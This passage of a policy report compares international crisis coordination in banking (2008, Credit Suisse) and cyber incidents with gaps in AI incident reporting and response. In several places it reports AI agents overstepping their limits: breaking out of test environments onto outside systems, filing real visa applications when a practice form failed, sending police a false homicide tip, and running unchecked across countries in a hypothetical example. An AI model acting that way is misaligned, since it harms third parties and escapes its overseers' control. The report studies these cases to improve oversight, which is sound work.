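On 8 October 2008, five days after the Dutch purchase, six central banks announced interest rate cuts together at noon London time. They were the Federal Reserve, the ECB, the Bank of England and the central banks of Canada, Sweden and Switzerland, and most cut by half a percentage point. China cut its rates the same day, and Japan, whose rates were already close to zero, expressed support.

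The cuts were much easier to agree than a bank rescue because each central bank used its own powers in its own country, and none had to pay for another's decision. The governors also knew each other well from regular meetings in Basel. A few phone calls could settle the timing, though each bank's decision-makers still had to approve its cut. The cuts had only a modest effect at first. American shares fell again that day, and the week became one of the worst in the New York stock market's history.

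Swap lines probably did more. The Federal Reserve opened the first two of the crisis in December 2007, with the ECB and the Swiss National Bank. From 13 October 2008 it removed the limits on what several of the largest central banks could draw, and by the end of that month it had lines with 14 central banks. The borrowers owed it about $580 billion at the peak in December, and all of them repaid. In 2013 the Federal Reserve and five other central banks made their lines permanent so they would not need to negotiate them during the next crisis.

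Cooperation among a few authorities leaves others out. The Federal Reserve chose which countries received dollars, and most received none. Chatham House also notes that poorer countries hit by the crisis had little say in the rules that followed.

### Credit Suisse, March 2023

The crisis management groups were first seriously tested when Credit Suisse, Switzerland's second-largest bank, lost the confidence of its customers. The dates below come from the FSB.

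| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | FINMA, the Swiss supervisor, begins intensive meetings of the bank's crisis management group. |
| Early October 2022 | Outflows reach CHF 12 billion to 15 billion a day. Detailed planning for a failure begins. |
| November 2022 | FINMA completes a first valuation for a bail-in, and invites two more American regulators to join the group. |
| Wednesday 15 March 2023 | Outflows resume after bank failures in the United States. Credit Suisse asks the Swiss National Bank for help. |
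| Saturday 18 March | The group's members receive near-final documents for a bail-in. |
| Sunday 19 March | Credit Suisse agrees to a takeover by its larger rival, UBS. |
| 12 June | The takeover is completed. |

On that Sunday the Swiss authorities had two workable options: a takeover by UBS or the prepared plan. Under the plan, they would have wiped out the shareholders and converted more than CHF 50 billion of debt into shares. Credit Suisse would have reopened on Monday with capital equal to about 44 per cent of its risk-weighted assets, several times what regulators normally require. FINMA was ready to carry out the plan if the talks with UBS failed.

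The government preferred the sale. It issued an emergency decree that let the sale proceed without a vote by either bank's shareholders, avoiding the obstacle that had stopped Barclays in 2008. UBS paid CHF 3 billion in shares. The state promised to cover up to CHF 9 billion of losses beyond the first CHF 5 billion, which UBS would bear, and the central bank offered the two banks up to CHF 200 billion in loans, half of them backed by the state. On the same day, the six central banks with permanent swap lines announced that they would offer dollars daily instead of weekly.

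Switzerland's finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, said she did not want her country to be the first to experiment with closing a global bank, according to BusinessLIVE's *Switzerland was right to back Credit Suisse rescue plan, report notes* (2023). The Swiss authorities feared that a bail-in would spread panic in already nervous markets. Host authorities, which had no veto over the home country's decision, had told the FSB's reviewers that they were confident in the plan. Most of the foreign authorities and private institutions that a Swiss expert group interviewed thought the risk of a global crisis was considerably less serious than the Swiss authorities did.

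Foreign regulators nonetheless had to be ready for either outcome. FINMA gave them English translations of its draft legal documents, because English law governed some of the debt and other countries had to recognise the Swiss decision for it to take effect there. American law caused the most trouble. Investors in the United States held a large proportion of the bonds, and converting them into shares would have counted as a sale of securities. The bank would have had to register the sale or rely on an exemption that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could not confirm in advance.

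The SEC was not an original member of the crisis management group, and joining took time because its commissioners first had to approve the group's cooperation agreement. The SEC and FINMA discussed the problem with the bank over several months and found an approach they expected to satisfy the law. SEC staff still saw legal difficulties and thought the required disclosures would be hard to compile over a weekend without earlier preparation.

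The sale also affected investors outside the group. FINMA ordered the bank to cancel about CHF 16 billion of a risky type of bond, even though shareholders, who normally lose everything first, received something. This alarmed holders of similar bonds elsewhere, and authorities including the Bank of England and the Hong Kong Monetary Authority issued statements to reassure them. The FSB recommended keeping more countries informed in future, especially those whose markets open first.

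The FSB concluded that its framework was sound because it had given Switzerland a workable alternative. That conclusion is generous, since authorities that had built the framework wrote the review, in consultation with those who had handled the failures, and nobody can know whether the unused plan would have worked. The evidence that preparation helped is stronger. FINMA had expected to need seven to ten days to carry out a resolution and cut this to five. The final weekend followed about eight months of meetings, valuations and legal drafting.

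Regulators had prepared much less for the American failures that month. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank, which had $192 billion in deposits at the end of 2022, withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March and were about to withdraw another $100 billion. Regulators had little planning material for the bank and almost no time to produce any. They still closed it the next day and protected all its depositors over the weekend, because they already had the legal powers and the money. The Bank of England sold the bank's British subsidiary to HSBC for £1 before business opened on Monday. A written plan may therefore matter less than standing powers when most of the decisions fall within one country.

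### Why speed was possible, and why it wasn't enough

Chatham House attributes the quick response in 2008 partly to existing institutions and to emergency powers concentrated in a few hands. It adds that the major economies faced the same harm at the same time and understood how it was spreading. This explanation fits the central banks well, since a few governors could make the decisions, they trusted each other's technical judgement, and their banks could create the money they lent.

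It explains less of what happened to individual banks. A worldwide panic hurts every large economy, but a single bank's losses fall on particular people, and ministers answer to their own voters for those losses. Mervyn King, governor of the Bank of England during the crisis, described banks as "global in life, but national in death". Britain's refusal over Lehman and the Dutch purchase of part of Fortis both fit that description. Long acquaintance between supervisors could not overcome this, because the supervisors did not have to find the money themselves.

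Money made some agreements possible, though. The Swiss guarantee gave UBS a reason to accept a purchase it might otherwise have refused, and the central bank's loans kept Credit Suisse open until the sale was complete. In the four-country example, the authorities have no obvious equivalent. A cloud provider that suspends a customer on weak evidence at B's request risks a lawsuit, and a developer that halts its model at A's request loses revenue from all its other customers. Companies might agree faster if governments promised to compensate them for a mistaken halt, but the governments would have to settle beforehand which of them would pay.

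A few companies develop the most capable AI models, much as a few dozen banks matter to the whole financial system, so a crisis group for each company would be manageable. Each group would need the authorities that know the company best. The SEC's late entry suggests that it would also need any authority whose laws could block the plan.

Bank supervisors can usually choose to act when markets are closed, which stops at least part of the run. AI incidents have no such pause. AI agents keep working through the weekend, when the people who might stop them are harder to reach, as Hugging Face found in July 2026. Officials facing a live AI incident would have to create their own pause, for instance by taking the affected systems offline, before they could hold negotiations like those between Swiss authorities and UBS.

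### Cyber attacks on the financial system

Financial authorities have also prepared for cyberattacks on banks, where they cannot count on having a weekend to respond either. The G7 Cyber Expert Group brings together officials from the seven countries' finance ministries, central banks and supervisors. Its work includes coordinating the G7's response to cyber incidents in finance, according to the British government's page *G7 Cyber Expert Group* (2025).

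The group concluded its latest cross-border exercise on 18 May 2026. US Treasury's *G7 2026 Cross Border Coordination Exercise (CBCE)* (2026) describes a simulated large-scale attack on all seven countries at once. The exercise tested improvements made since a similar one in 2024, and the group has also adopted a strategy to hold exercises more often. The announcement gives no results, so outsiders cannot tell how quickly the participants agreed. It also does not mention AI in describing the simulated attack.

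AI was already on the agenda, however. In September 2025 the G7 Cyber Expert Group (2025) had encouraged governments to monitor the risks, including those from AI agents. Its statement set no rules or supervisory expectations (Regulation Tomorrow, *Managing AI related cyber risks*, 2025). The day after the 2026 exercise, G7 finance ministers and central bank governors (2026) reported that, because of recent frontier models, the group was mapping AI's cyber risks and working to improve information sharing. Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, named Anthropic's Mythos as an example of such a model, according to Mondo Visione's *Discussions On The Second Day Of The G7 Finance Ministers* (2026).

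In October, after a meeting in Bangkok, Katayama said the G7 would hold joint exercises on AI-driven attacks (Colliander, *AI-attacker mot banker ökar*, 2026). Finance ministries and central banks would test their existing procedures, and private banks might take part in some scenarios (InternetUA, *Країни G7 проведуть спільні навчання для захисту фінансової системи від кібератак*, 2026). Including private banks seems sensible because banks and payment companies run most of the systems an attacker would target. By mid-October, the ministers had not set a date for the exercises (EconoTimes, *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks*, 2026).

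The EU has been building its own arrangement, the systemic cyber incident coordination framework (EU-SCICF). It began with a December 2021 recommendation from the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors threats to the whole financial system. The recommendation isn't binding, but the authorities it addresses must act on it or explain why they have not (ESRB, 2026).

The EU's three supervisory authorities, for banking, insurance and securities markets, are responsible for setting up a framework to coordinate authorities during systemic cyber incidents. Neopay's *ESAs establish framework to strengthen coordination in case of systemic cyber incidents* reproduces their plan, which has a permanent secretariat, a forum that tests procedures in normal times, and a crisis body that coordinates authorities during an incident. Members would alert each other to a possible systemic threat.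 If the threat became real, they would agree on measures to protect the financial system as a whole, according to Diritto Bancario's *EU-SCICF factsheet* (2024). Because the authorities keep their own powers, the framework would not by itself let one of them give orders to another.

It will also have to pick out the few incidents that matter. EU rules require financial firms to report serious technology failures, and firms reported more than 3,300 in 2025, according to MLex's *ICT-related incidents report shows growing risk in EU's financial sector* (2026). A third had effects across borders, or about three a day. Only a tenth of all the incidents related to cybersecurity, so a faulty update or a failed supplier is the more common cause. The first report of an attack by AI agents could easily look like a report of one of those problems.

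On 25 June 2026 the ESRB issued a formal warning, *Systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026). It called for a coordinated response including AI developers and software companies as well as banks and authorities, according to MFSA's *Frontier AI Models Could Strain Cyber Resilience in the Financial System*. A longer report in July, *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), lists a "collapse of defensive time buffers" among the effects of such models. The EU's supervisory authorities backed the warning and are working with national supervisors on what to expect of firms (ESMA's *The ESAs support ESRB warning on systemic cyber risks*). Chatham House has suggested extending the FSB's crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI.

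Financial authorities still depend on AI developers for early information. On 7 April 2026 the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called the heads of large American banks to an unannounced meeting about Anthropic's model Mythos. ActuIA's *AI & Banks* reports that the ECB called in its own banks six or seven weeks later, and attributes the gap to Anthropic's decisions about who could use the model early, not to better American rules. The ECB and the Federal Reserve work together more closely than almost any other two public authorities and have a permanent swap line, but neither could decide which banks would have access to Mythos.

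## Who must be told about an AI incident, and how soon?

Financial authorities and, in the Medicare case, the Australian government have depended on AI developers for early information. Reporting laws are supposed to reduce that dependence by requiring companies to report incidents. The EU and several American states now have such laws, with deadlines ranging from a few hours to 15 days. But in the four-country example, only one report would be due in the first 24 hours, and it would come from a hospital that does not know AI is involved.

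### What the laws require

AI laws mostly require the company that made the model to report an incident, while cybersecurity laws require the organisation under attack to report it, whatever the cause. The table covers the main rules of both kinds. The deadlines for the two American states come from *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). The European deadlines come from the laws themselves and from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act.

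| Rule | Who reports, and what triggers the duty | Deadline | Recipient | Must the recipient tell other countries? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI Act, Article 55** (since August 2025) | Makers of the most capable general-purpose models, after a "serious incident" | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The article imposes no such duty |
| **EU code of practice** (since August 2025) | Makers of those models that have signed the code | First report within 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | As above | No |
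| **AI Act, Article 73** (see below for dates) | Providers of "high-risk" AI systems, after a serious incident | 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | The authority in the member state where the incident happened | It must tell the European Commission at once |
| **California's SB 53** (since January 2026) | Developers of the most advanced models, after a "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable public safety agency in urgent cases | No |
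| **New York's RAISE Act** (from January 2027) | As in California, with essentially the same trigger | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | No |
| **NIS2** (since October 2024) | Organisations in important sectors, including hospitals and cloud providers, after a "significant" cyber incident | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller report in 72, final report in a month | The national CERT or cybersecurity authority | Yes, other affected EU countries |
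| **DORA** (since January 2025) | Banks and other financial firms, after a "major" technology incident | 4 hours after classifying it as major, and at most 24 hours after noticing it | The national financial supervisor | Through EU bodies, which notify other EU countries it concerns |

Under the AI Act, an incident is serious if it leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. California's definition is narrower, and much of it depends on deaths, injuries or a catastrophe. A catastrophe is an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users but falls below both thresholds.

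The two cybersecurity laws are easier to apply under pressure. NIS2 covers incidents capable of causing severe disruption, so a hospital can report before anyone is hurt. DORA uses several measurable thresholds, most of which a duty officer can check without a lawyer. They include more than 100,000 affected clients, more than 24 hours of disruption, and effects in at least two member states.

Article 73 has limited practical importance for now. It was due to apply from August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone the main rules on those. The rules are now due to apply from December 2027 to systems used in sensitive areas such as recruitment or credit scoring, and from August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that writes software or tests security would often not count as high-risk anyway.

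The last column of the table shows the weakest part of the system for a cross-border incident. Only NIS2 and DORA provide for warning other countries, and neither extends those warnings beyond the EU. California's emergency office may, but need not, pass a report to the federal government, and neither American law requires anyone to alert a foreign government.

### The Hugging Face break-in under these rules

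*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, recounts that California officials said the break-in did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. SB 53's clause on models that deceive their developer comes closer to what happened, but it applies only if the behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It also excludes tests designed to provoke deception.

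Shorter deadlines would not have changed this result. From the start of 2027, New York and Illinois will both give developers 72 hours to report an incident, but they will define an incident essentially as California does. Fischer and Presta conclude that no known case of an agent breaking out has clearly met that definition.

OpenAI notified the EU. It has signed the code of practice, which gives it five days from learning of its model's role to report a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI learned of that role on 20 July, so a first report would have been due by 25 July, and the company seems to have contacted the AI Office by 21 July. It is less clear whether the AI Act itself required a report, since the break-in arguably caused none of the harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident. Fischer and Presta note that the Commission has said serious incidents include cybersecurity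 breaches, but only in non-binding guidance.

None of these deadlines would have brought the news any sooner, because each starts when the company discovers the incident, and OpenAI's staff had not recognised one in June.

A deadline would have been more useful in the Medicare case. OpenAI had documented that break-in by 12 August but did not write to Australia until 10 September. A 72-hour limit would have required a report by 15 August, 26 days sooner, and even California's 15-day limit would have required one two weeks sooner. But the report would have gone to officials in New York or California, who would have had no duty to tell the Australian government, so Australia might not have learned of the break-in any earlier.

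### What falls due in the first 24 hours

To apply the rules to the four-country example, suppose the developer in A is a Californian company that has signed the EU code, and B, C and D are EU members. The hospital notices the failure at about hour 0. The company learns of its model's involvement at hour 6, when the cloud provider in B contacts it.

| Who reports | What falls due | Latest time |
|---|---|---|
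| Hospital in D | NIS2 early warning to D's CERT or cybersecurity authority | About hour 24 |
| Company in A | Urgent report under SB 53, if the incident qualifies and lives are at imminent risk | Hour 30 |
| Company in A | First report under the EU code, if the disruption counts as serious and irreversible | Hour 54 |
| Hospital in D | Fuller NIS2 report | About hour 72 |
| Company in A | First report under the EU code for a serious cybersecurity breach | Hour 126 |

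In its early warning, the hospital states whether it suspects a malicious act and whether other countries might be affected, but it cannot say whose model is responsible. NIS2 then requires D's authorities to tell other affected member states "without undue delay", but sets no deadline in hours. The CERT should give the hospital a first response within 24 hours where possible.

The cloud providers in B and C probably owe no report, because their own services are working normally. Yet B's provider knows by hour 6 which customer is renting the attacking servers. The company in A knows by then which accounts to cut off, and it could withhold that until hour 30 without breaking any rule in the table. In the example, a provider chooses to pass on the information that stops the agents in B because D's CERT asks for it.

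D would be worse off under American federal law. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022, will require operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, but only once a final rule takes effect. That rule had already missed its legal deadline when SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) described it in July. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that it was still awaiting White House review on 10 November. CISA has meanwhile added more detail about attackers' techniques to its incident report form.

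### Eight criteria for an international alarm

All of these rules decide when a company or a hospital must inform an authority. Gomez and colleagues asked the next question, which is when an incident needs an international response. They compared rules for health, nuclear safety, finance and cybersecurity, started with 27 possible criteria and kept eight, which an assessor works through in order:

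1. Was AI a cause of the incident?
2. Do existing rules exclude it, for example because it was military?
3. Did an AI system help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did someone take model weights, or did the developer lose control?
4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones, so that they should count together?
5. Has a recognised kind of harm occurred, and how severe is it?
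6. Does containing it require several countries?
7. Does permanent damage in one country have effects in others?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness elsewhere?

The three possible results are "escalate", which calls for international coordination, "alert", which calls for sharing information or offering help, and "discard", which calls for no international response. A yes to the third question leads directly to escalation, even if no one has been harmed. Harm in the top two of five severity levels also leads to escalation if it is spreading across borders. A near miss leads to an alert.

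The researchers tested the criteria on ten incidents, asking at each step what evidence would have been available. They then varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the result would change. The result was "escalate" for five incidents, "alert" for two and "discard" for three.

The criteria worked best on single, severe events in which AI played an obvious role. A Chinese-linked group's use of Anthropic's Claude for espionage in several countries led to immediate escalation. An exposed database on a platform for AI agents had done little damage but held 1.5 million access tokens, so it became an alert under the question about near misses. The assessors discarded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved.

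The exercise also revealed four faults in existing laws. The most serious for a live incident is that most reporting duties apply only once harm is confirmed. A developer may see someone copying its model weights but cannot see what the thief does with them, so a rule that applies only after injuries takes effect too late. What Gomez and colleagues call detection asymmetry makes this worse. The companies that can see most dangers developing have the least reason to report them, while the authorities that could judge the harm don't see them.

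California's SB 53 refers to "a single incident" and has no way to add up related ones, so a hundred small break-ins by one model might never reach its threshold. DORA, by contrast, makes firms combine incidents with the same root cause. Some definitions are also hard to apply quickly. An engineer on night duty cannot be expected to decide whether an agent has breached an EU law on fundamental rights.

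The fourth fault concerns harm with no clear beginning or end, such as the psychological effects of chatbots on large numbers of people. Gomez and colleagues propose monitoring such harm continuously and raising an alarm when its rate exceeds an agreed level, as banks do with fraud losses. The idea is sensible but is of little relevance to an incident that lasts a day.

The test supports the criticism of existing laws better than it supports the new criteria. Ten incidents is a small sample, and other assessors might have judged them differently, as the paper acknowledges. In two of the five escalated cases, the Grok images and the psychological harm from chatbots, no single category of harm reached the required level when assessors used the scale's own measurements. Assessors escalated them by judging the harm as a whole, which seems right but does not quite follow the rule. Because the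 ten cases were already notable, the test provides almost no evidence of how often the criteria would escalate trivial incidents.

The order of the questions may also cause trouble. At hour 1 in the four-country example, D suspects ordinary criminals or a software fault, so its assessor might stop at the first question. The question allows for degrees of confidence, but D has no particular reason to suspect AI. A health ministry can report an outbreak, and a hospital can report an incident under NIS2, without knowing the cause. AI criteria that begin with the cause suit A better, since A is the most likely to know it, but A is also the least likely to want an international alarm.

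### Early triggers and false alarms

Officials who wait for proof may lose the hours in which they could stop the agents, but there will be too many signs of misbehaviour for them to act on every one. Dempsey, in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, cites one account that puts misaligned behaviour by leading developers' models at tens of thousands of incidents. Even 10,000 incidents a year would average about 27 a day.

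Authorities can tolerate more false alarms when each one triggers a smaller response. The threshold for a call between two duty officers can be much lower than for an order to halt a widely used model. The cybersecurity laws already work somewhat like this, since a NIS2 early warning doesn't commit anyone to a particular response, and a bank that reports an incident as major can later reclassify it.

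The "alert" result in the criteria would serve the same purpose. It resembles the intermediate level of alert that WHO still lacks.

A short list of events that always trigger a report also helps, but someone still has to recognise them. Loss of developer control is the listed event that best fits the 2026 break-ins, but it is also the vaguest. OpenAI's staff could have called what they saw on 27 June a loss of control, but they effectively treated it as a test that had gone slightly wrong. A usable trigger would have to describe something a monitor can observe, such as an agent reaching the open internet from a test that is supposed to have no connection to it.

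### The American federal process

The US government moved towards early reporting in October 2026, though Fischer and Presta find that so far no federal statute clearly requires companies to report a breakout. The first step came after Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website, after a practice copy of the form failed to load. The White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately and move quickly to remedy any harm, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes the task force's warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

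At its first formal meeting on 15 October, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for developers to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. It also asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks, including the control of models, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The task force has 120 days for its work, until about mid-February 2027.

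On 12 November the task force also discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks on them, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which relays Reuters reporting. At the time, the law that encourages American companies to share information about cyber threats was close to expiring.

The day after Michael's appointment, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance for organisations that train or test highly capable agents with little human supervision. Its ten practices range from limiting what agents can reach to sharing information publicly, and the ninth is "Notify Government".

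The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take and that break the limits or safeguards their operator set. The definition does not require harm, or even an effect outside the company. It would cover the visa applications and very probably what OpenAI's staff saw on 27 June. The agencies also define a near miss as an event that stopped short of a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

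The definition leaves out agents that follow an attacker's instructions. If a criminal had directed the agents in the four-country example, the hospitals would have suffered the same damage, but it would not have counted as a control incident. That distinction helps engineers who study why models misbehave, but it is mostly irrelevant to D. The task force's own process is supposed to also cover hacks and jailbreaks, in which users get round a model's safeguards.

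Several of the practices would help during a live incident. Developers should hold drills and be able to block or terminate agents quickly. They should also have a channel through which outsiders can report incidents to them. Hugging Face could have used one in July to ask OpenAI about the server name it had found. Developers should also decide in advance how to score an incident's severity, but the agencies say severity scores need further work, so two companies could rank the same event very differently.

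Responsibilities also remain unsettled. On 2 November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarised what more than 400 participants had discussed in May. It still listed as future work how to share incident information and how to divide responsibilities among developers, deployers and users.

### Reports for learning and warnings for responders

Most writing about incident reporting focuses on learning from incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists uses such as preventing repeated harm, discovering new risks, judging whether safeguards work and estimating risks for insurers. None of these uses requires a report within hours, and a better report that takes three weeks is usually preferable. Healey (2026) argues in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* that policymakers should tie cyber incident reporting to the public purposes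 it serves.

The people who receive a warning need to know which accounts and internet addresses the agents are using, whether the agents are still running, who can stop them and whom to call. Unlike a report for the record, a warning doesn't need to explain why the model misbehaved. OpenAI finished its internal investigation before sharing findings with Australia, treating a possible warning as a report for the record. It later admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings earlier.

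GovAI's seven proposals are mainly about learning from incidents, but some would also improve warnings. GovAI recommends that mandatory reporting include near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use, where both of OpenAI's break-ins began. It also calls for more reliable ways to trace agents to their source and for rules on what data developers must keep. If D could tell from the traffic at its hospitals whose agents were responsible, it could contact the company at hour 1 instead of waiting for news from B.

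The other proposals apply after the emergency. GovAI wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, along with plans to fix the failures. Regulators would follow up on these plans and share them across the industry. EU rules currently require neither an outside investigation nor routine sharing of the lessons. The Hugging Face case is a good argument for independent investigations, since OpenAI chose its own investigators and limited their review to seven days of events.

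GovAI also suggests trying out "safe harbors", which would give companies some legal protection for early and candid reports. Companies have reason to fear making such reports without protection. As Hoefer points out, a report that shows what failed and when engineers knew can help someone sue the company as much as it helps someone prevent the next incident. After the Hugging Face break-in, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to keep its records and said it might have broken the law, and Alabama followed with a subpoena on 20 August, according to Dempsey.

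The federal task force may be moving the same way. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post on a software company's news page, says that in November officials urged agencies to limit, for 12 months, the regulatory liability of companies that voluntarily report critical incidents. This needs confirmation from a better source. Even if the report is right, such limits would not stop state attorneys general or private plaintiffs from taking legal action.

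Legal protection is harder to justify for full reports than for warnings. A careless company could use a safe harbour to escape the consequences, and its victims would have reason to object. But governments could protect only the first message, so that nobody could treat sending an early warning as an admission of fault, while the company remained answerable for what its agents did. A message that contains addresses and a telephone number also gives lawyers little to dispute.

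In July, one of Anthropic's models sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic discovered this in late September and told the police in early October. A strict reporting deadline could have shortened the delay by only a few days, because the company did not know about the tip for about two months.

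## Who would lead the response?

Reporting laws determine which office receives a warning, but that office would rarely run the response. The United States, the EU, the UK and China all have plans for cyber attacks, and an incident caused by AI agents would mostly fall under them. The government bodies that know most about AI have at best a supporting role in those plans. No one has the lead between countries, and every obvious way of choosing a leader favours somebody with a conflict of interest or too little information.

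### The United States

American officials would probably start from a 2016 presidential directive, PPD-41, which divides a federal cyber response among several agencies. CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), a draft released for public comment, keeps the same division.

| Task | Who leads |
|---|---|
| Helping victims protect their systems | CISA |
| Investigating and pursuing whoever is responsible | The Justice Department and the FBI |
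| Providing intelligence | The Office of the Director of National Intelligence |
| Running the victim's own response | The victim |

In a "significant" incident, the lead agencies can form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, which sets objectives and plans the joint response. Issues it cannot settle go to the Cyber Response Group, which the White House runs. An incident is significant if it is likely to do demonstrable harm to interests such as public health, the economy or foreign relations. Hospital failures would qualify, but the Hugging Face break-in might not have. Under the draft, the government also typically stays out of a private company's handling of its own incident, which may help explain why no authority led the response in July.

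The plan suits human attackers better than AI agents. The FBI's task is to find whoever is responsible. A June executive order directs the attorney general to prioritise cases against individuals who use AI to break into computers, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). If agents act on their own, there may be no such individual. Fischer and Presta point out that the main American hacking law requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. In December the Justice Department promised to prosecute AI misconduct but said it would not be a "general regulator" of AI, according to Smalley's *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (2026). The urgent task in a live incident may be to help a developer find and stop its own agents, and none of the four tasks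 in the table clearly covers that.

Many people who would use these arrangements do not know them well. CISA's *Cyber Storm IX After Action Report* (2024), on a national cyber exercise, found that participants poorly understood how federal agencies coordinate in a significant incident. It also found that information sharing between international partners needed to improve.

President Trump added another body on 4 October 2026, when he announced the Super Intelligence Force. Its leaders include the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Clayton, who chairs it, has also taken charge of AI policy at the White House (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). Susie Wiles had previously coordinated the agencies for about eight months as the president's chief of staff.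 The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy* describes the gap that staff changes left. Foreign governments would have had to update their contacts in Washington that autumn.

The Force has political weight, but the tasks it has announced concern policy more than running a response. It discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to Stan. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run its working group on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments by AI companies that Trump has called "morally binding". In early December the Force met with six of the companies and set a deadline for external auditing (The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

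Clayton would probably still be central to the response to a serious AI emergency. The Force has told developers to disclose incidents immediately, and his own office leads on intelligence under the cyber plan. It is less clear whether the Force or the Cyber Response Group would settle a dispute between CISA and the FBI over, for example, whether to wipe a server or keep it as evidence.

The Commerce Department's testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, would mainly give advice, because it belongs to NIST, which writes standards and does not give orders. The centre helped write the October guidance on control incidents, which, Hoefer explains, creates channels for developers to share information with NIST, the NSA and CISA. Having three recipients makes it more likely that somebody reads the message, but also that each assumes another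 is dealing with it.

Gold Eagle, a newer group that the administration set up after the June executive order, comes closer to bringing the developers into a response. It includes AI developers and essential service providers. According to Verdict, it is supposed to organise joint responses across the public and private sectors, though it focuses mainly on software weaknesses that AI systems discover rather than agents already at large.

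The Future Society argues that the United States has no federal plan for what happens when an AI system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. This seems right for the period before anything has gone wrong, but the country does have a plan for when hospitals are failing, though it fits awkwardly.

### The European Union

In the EU, each member state leads on its own territory. The EU's cyber crisis plan, a non-binding recommendation that national ministers adopted in June 2025, describes how member states should work together. National CERTs exchange technical details through the CSIRTs Network. EU-CyCLONe, the network of national cyber crisis managers, builds a shared picture of the incident, assesses its effects, coordinates the response and advises politicians. It has a legal basis in NIS2 but cannot give member states orders.

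NIS2 gives EU-CyCLONe the job of coordinating "large-scale" incidents, meaning those that overwhelm one member state or significantly affect at least two. If B, C and D are all EU members, the four-country example may not qualify at first, because the hospitals are all in D, and B and C have the servers but no failing services of their own. For the incident to qualify, D would have to admit that it could not cope alone. The crisis managers could still talk to each other before then, but a cautious official in C could reasonably ask why the network was involved.

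Ministers have a separate procedure, the Integrated Political Crisis Response arrangements. The country holding the Council's rotating presidency decides whether to activate them, and can start with information sharing alone. Under full activation, the presidency chairs meetings of the affected states, EU institutions and outside experts to prepare decisions. The presidency changes every six months, and passes from Ireland to Lithuania at the start of 2027. In the COVID-19 pandemic, Croatia activated information sharing on 28 January 2020 and moved to full activation on 2 March, almost five weeks later. The arrangements can work faster than that, but they are designed to help ministers agree and are of little use to an engineer six hours into an incident.

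The AI Office deals more directly with the developers than any of these bodies, but it is a regulator, and the AI Act does not put it in charge of emergencies. EU-CyCLONe consists of national cyber authorities, and the Commission joins them when an incident is serious enough. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so it could share what it knows with EU-CyCLONe at that point, but someone would have to think to ask it.

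The AI Office's work as a regulator may also make companies less open with it in an emergency. Fischer and Presta note that the office opened an investigation after OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in. A regulator should do that, but a company that expects an investigation may have lawyers check every message, even though responders need rough guesses quickly.

The AI Act's national authorities are even less likely to lead. They supervise AI products in their own markets, and many member states missed the August 2025 deadline for naming them.

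### The United Kingdom and China

Britain's arrangements are simpler because they leave less doubt about who is senior. In the most serious category of cyber attack, ministers and the Cabinet Office provide strategic leadership through the emergency committee COBR. The NCSC coordinates the response across government and works closely with the police. Each department handles the consequences in its own field, so the health department would deal with the effects on hospitals. During WannaCry, the home secretary chaired a COBR meeting the day after the attack began, but people in the NHS were still unsure who was in charge.

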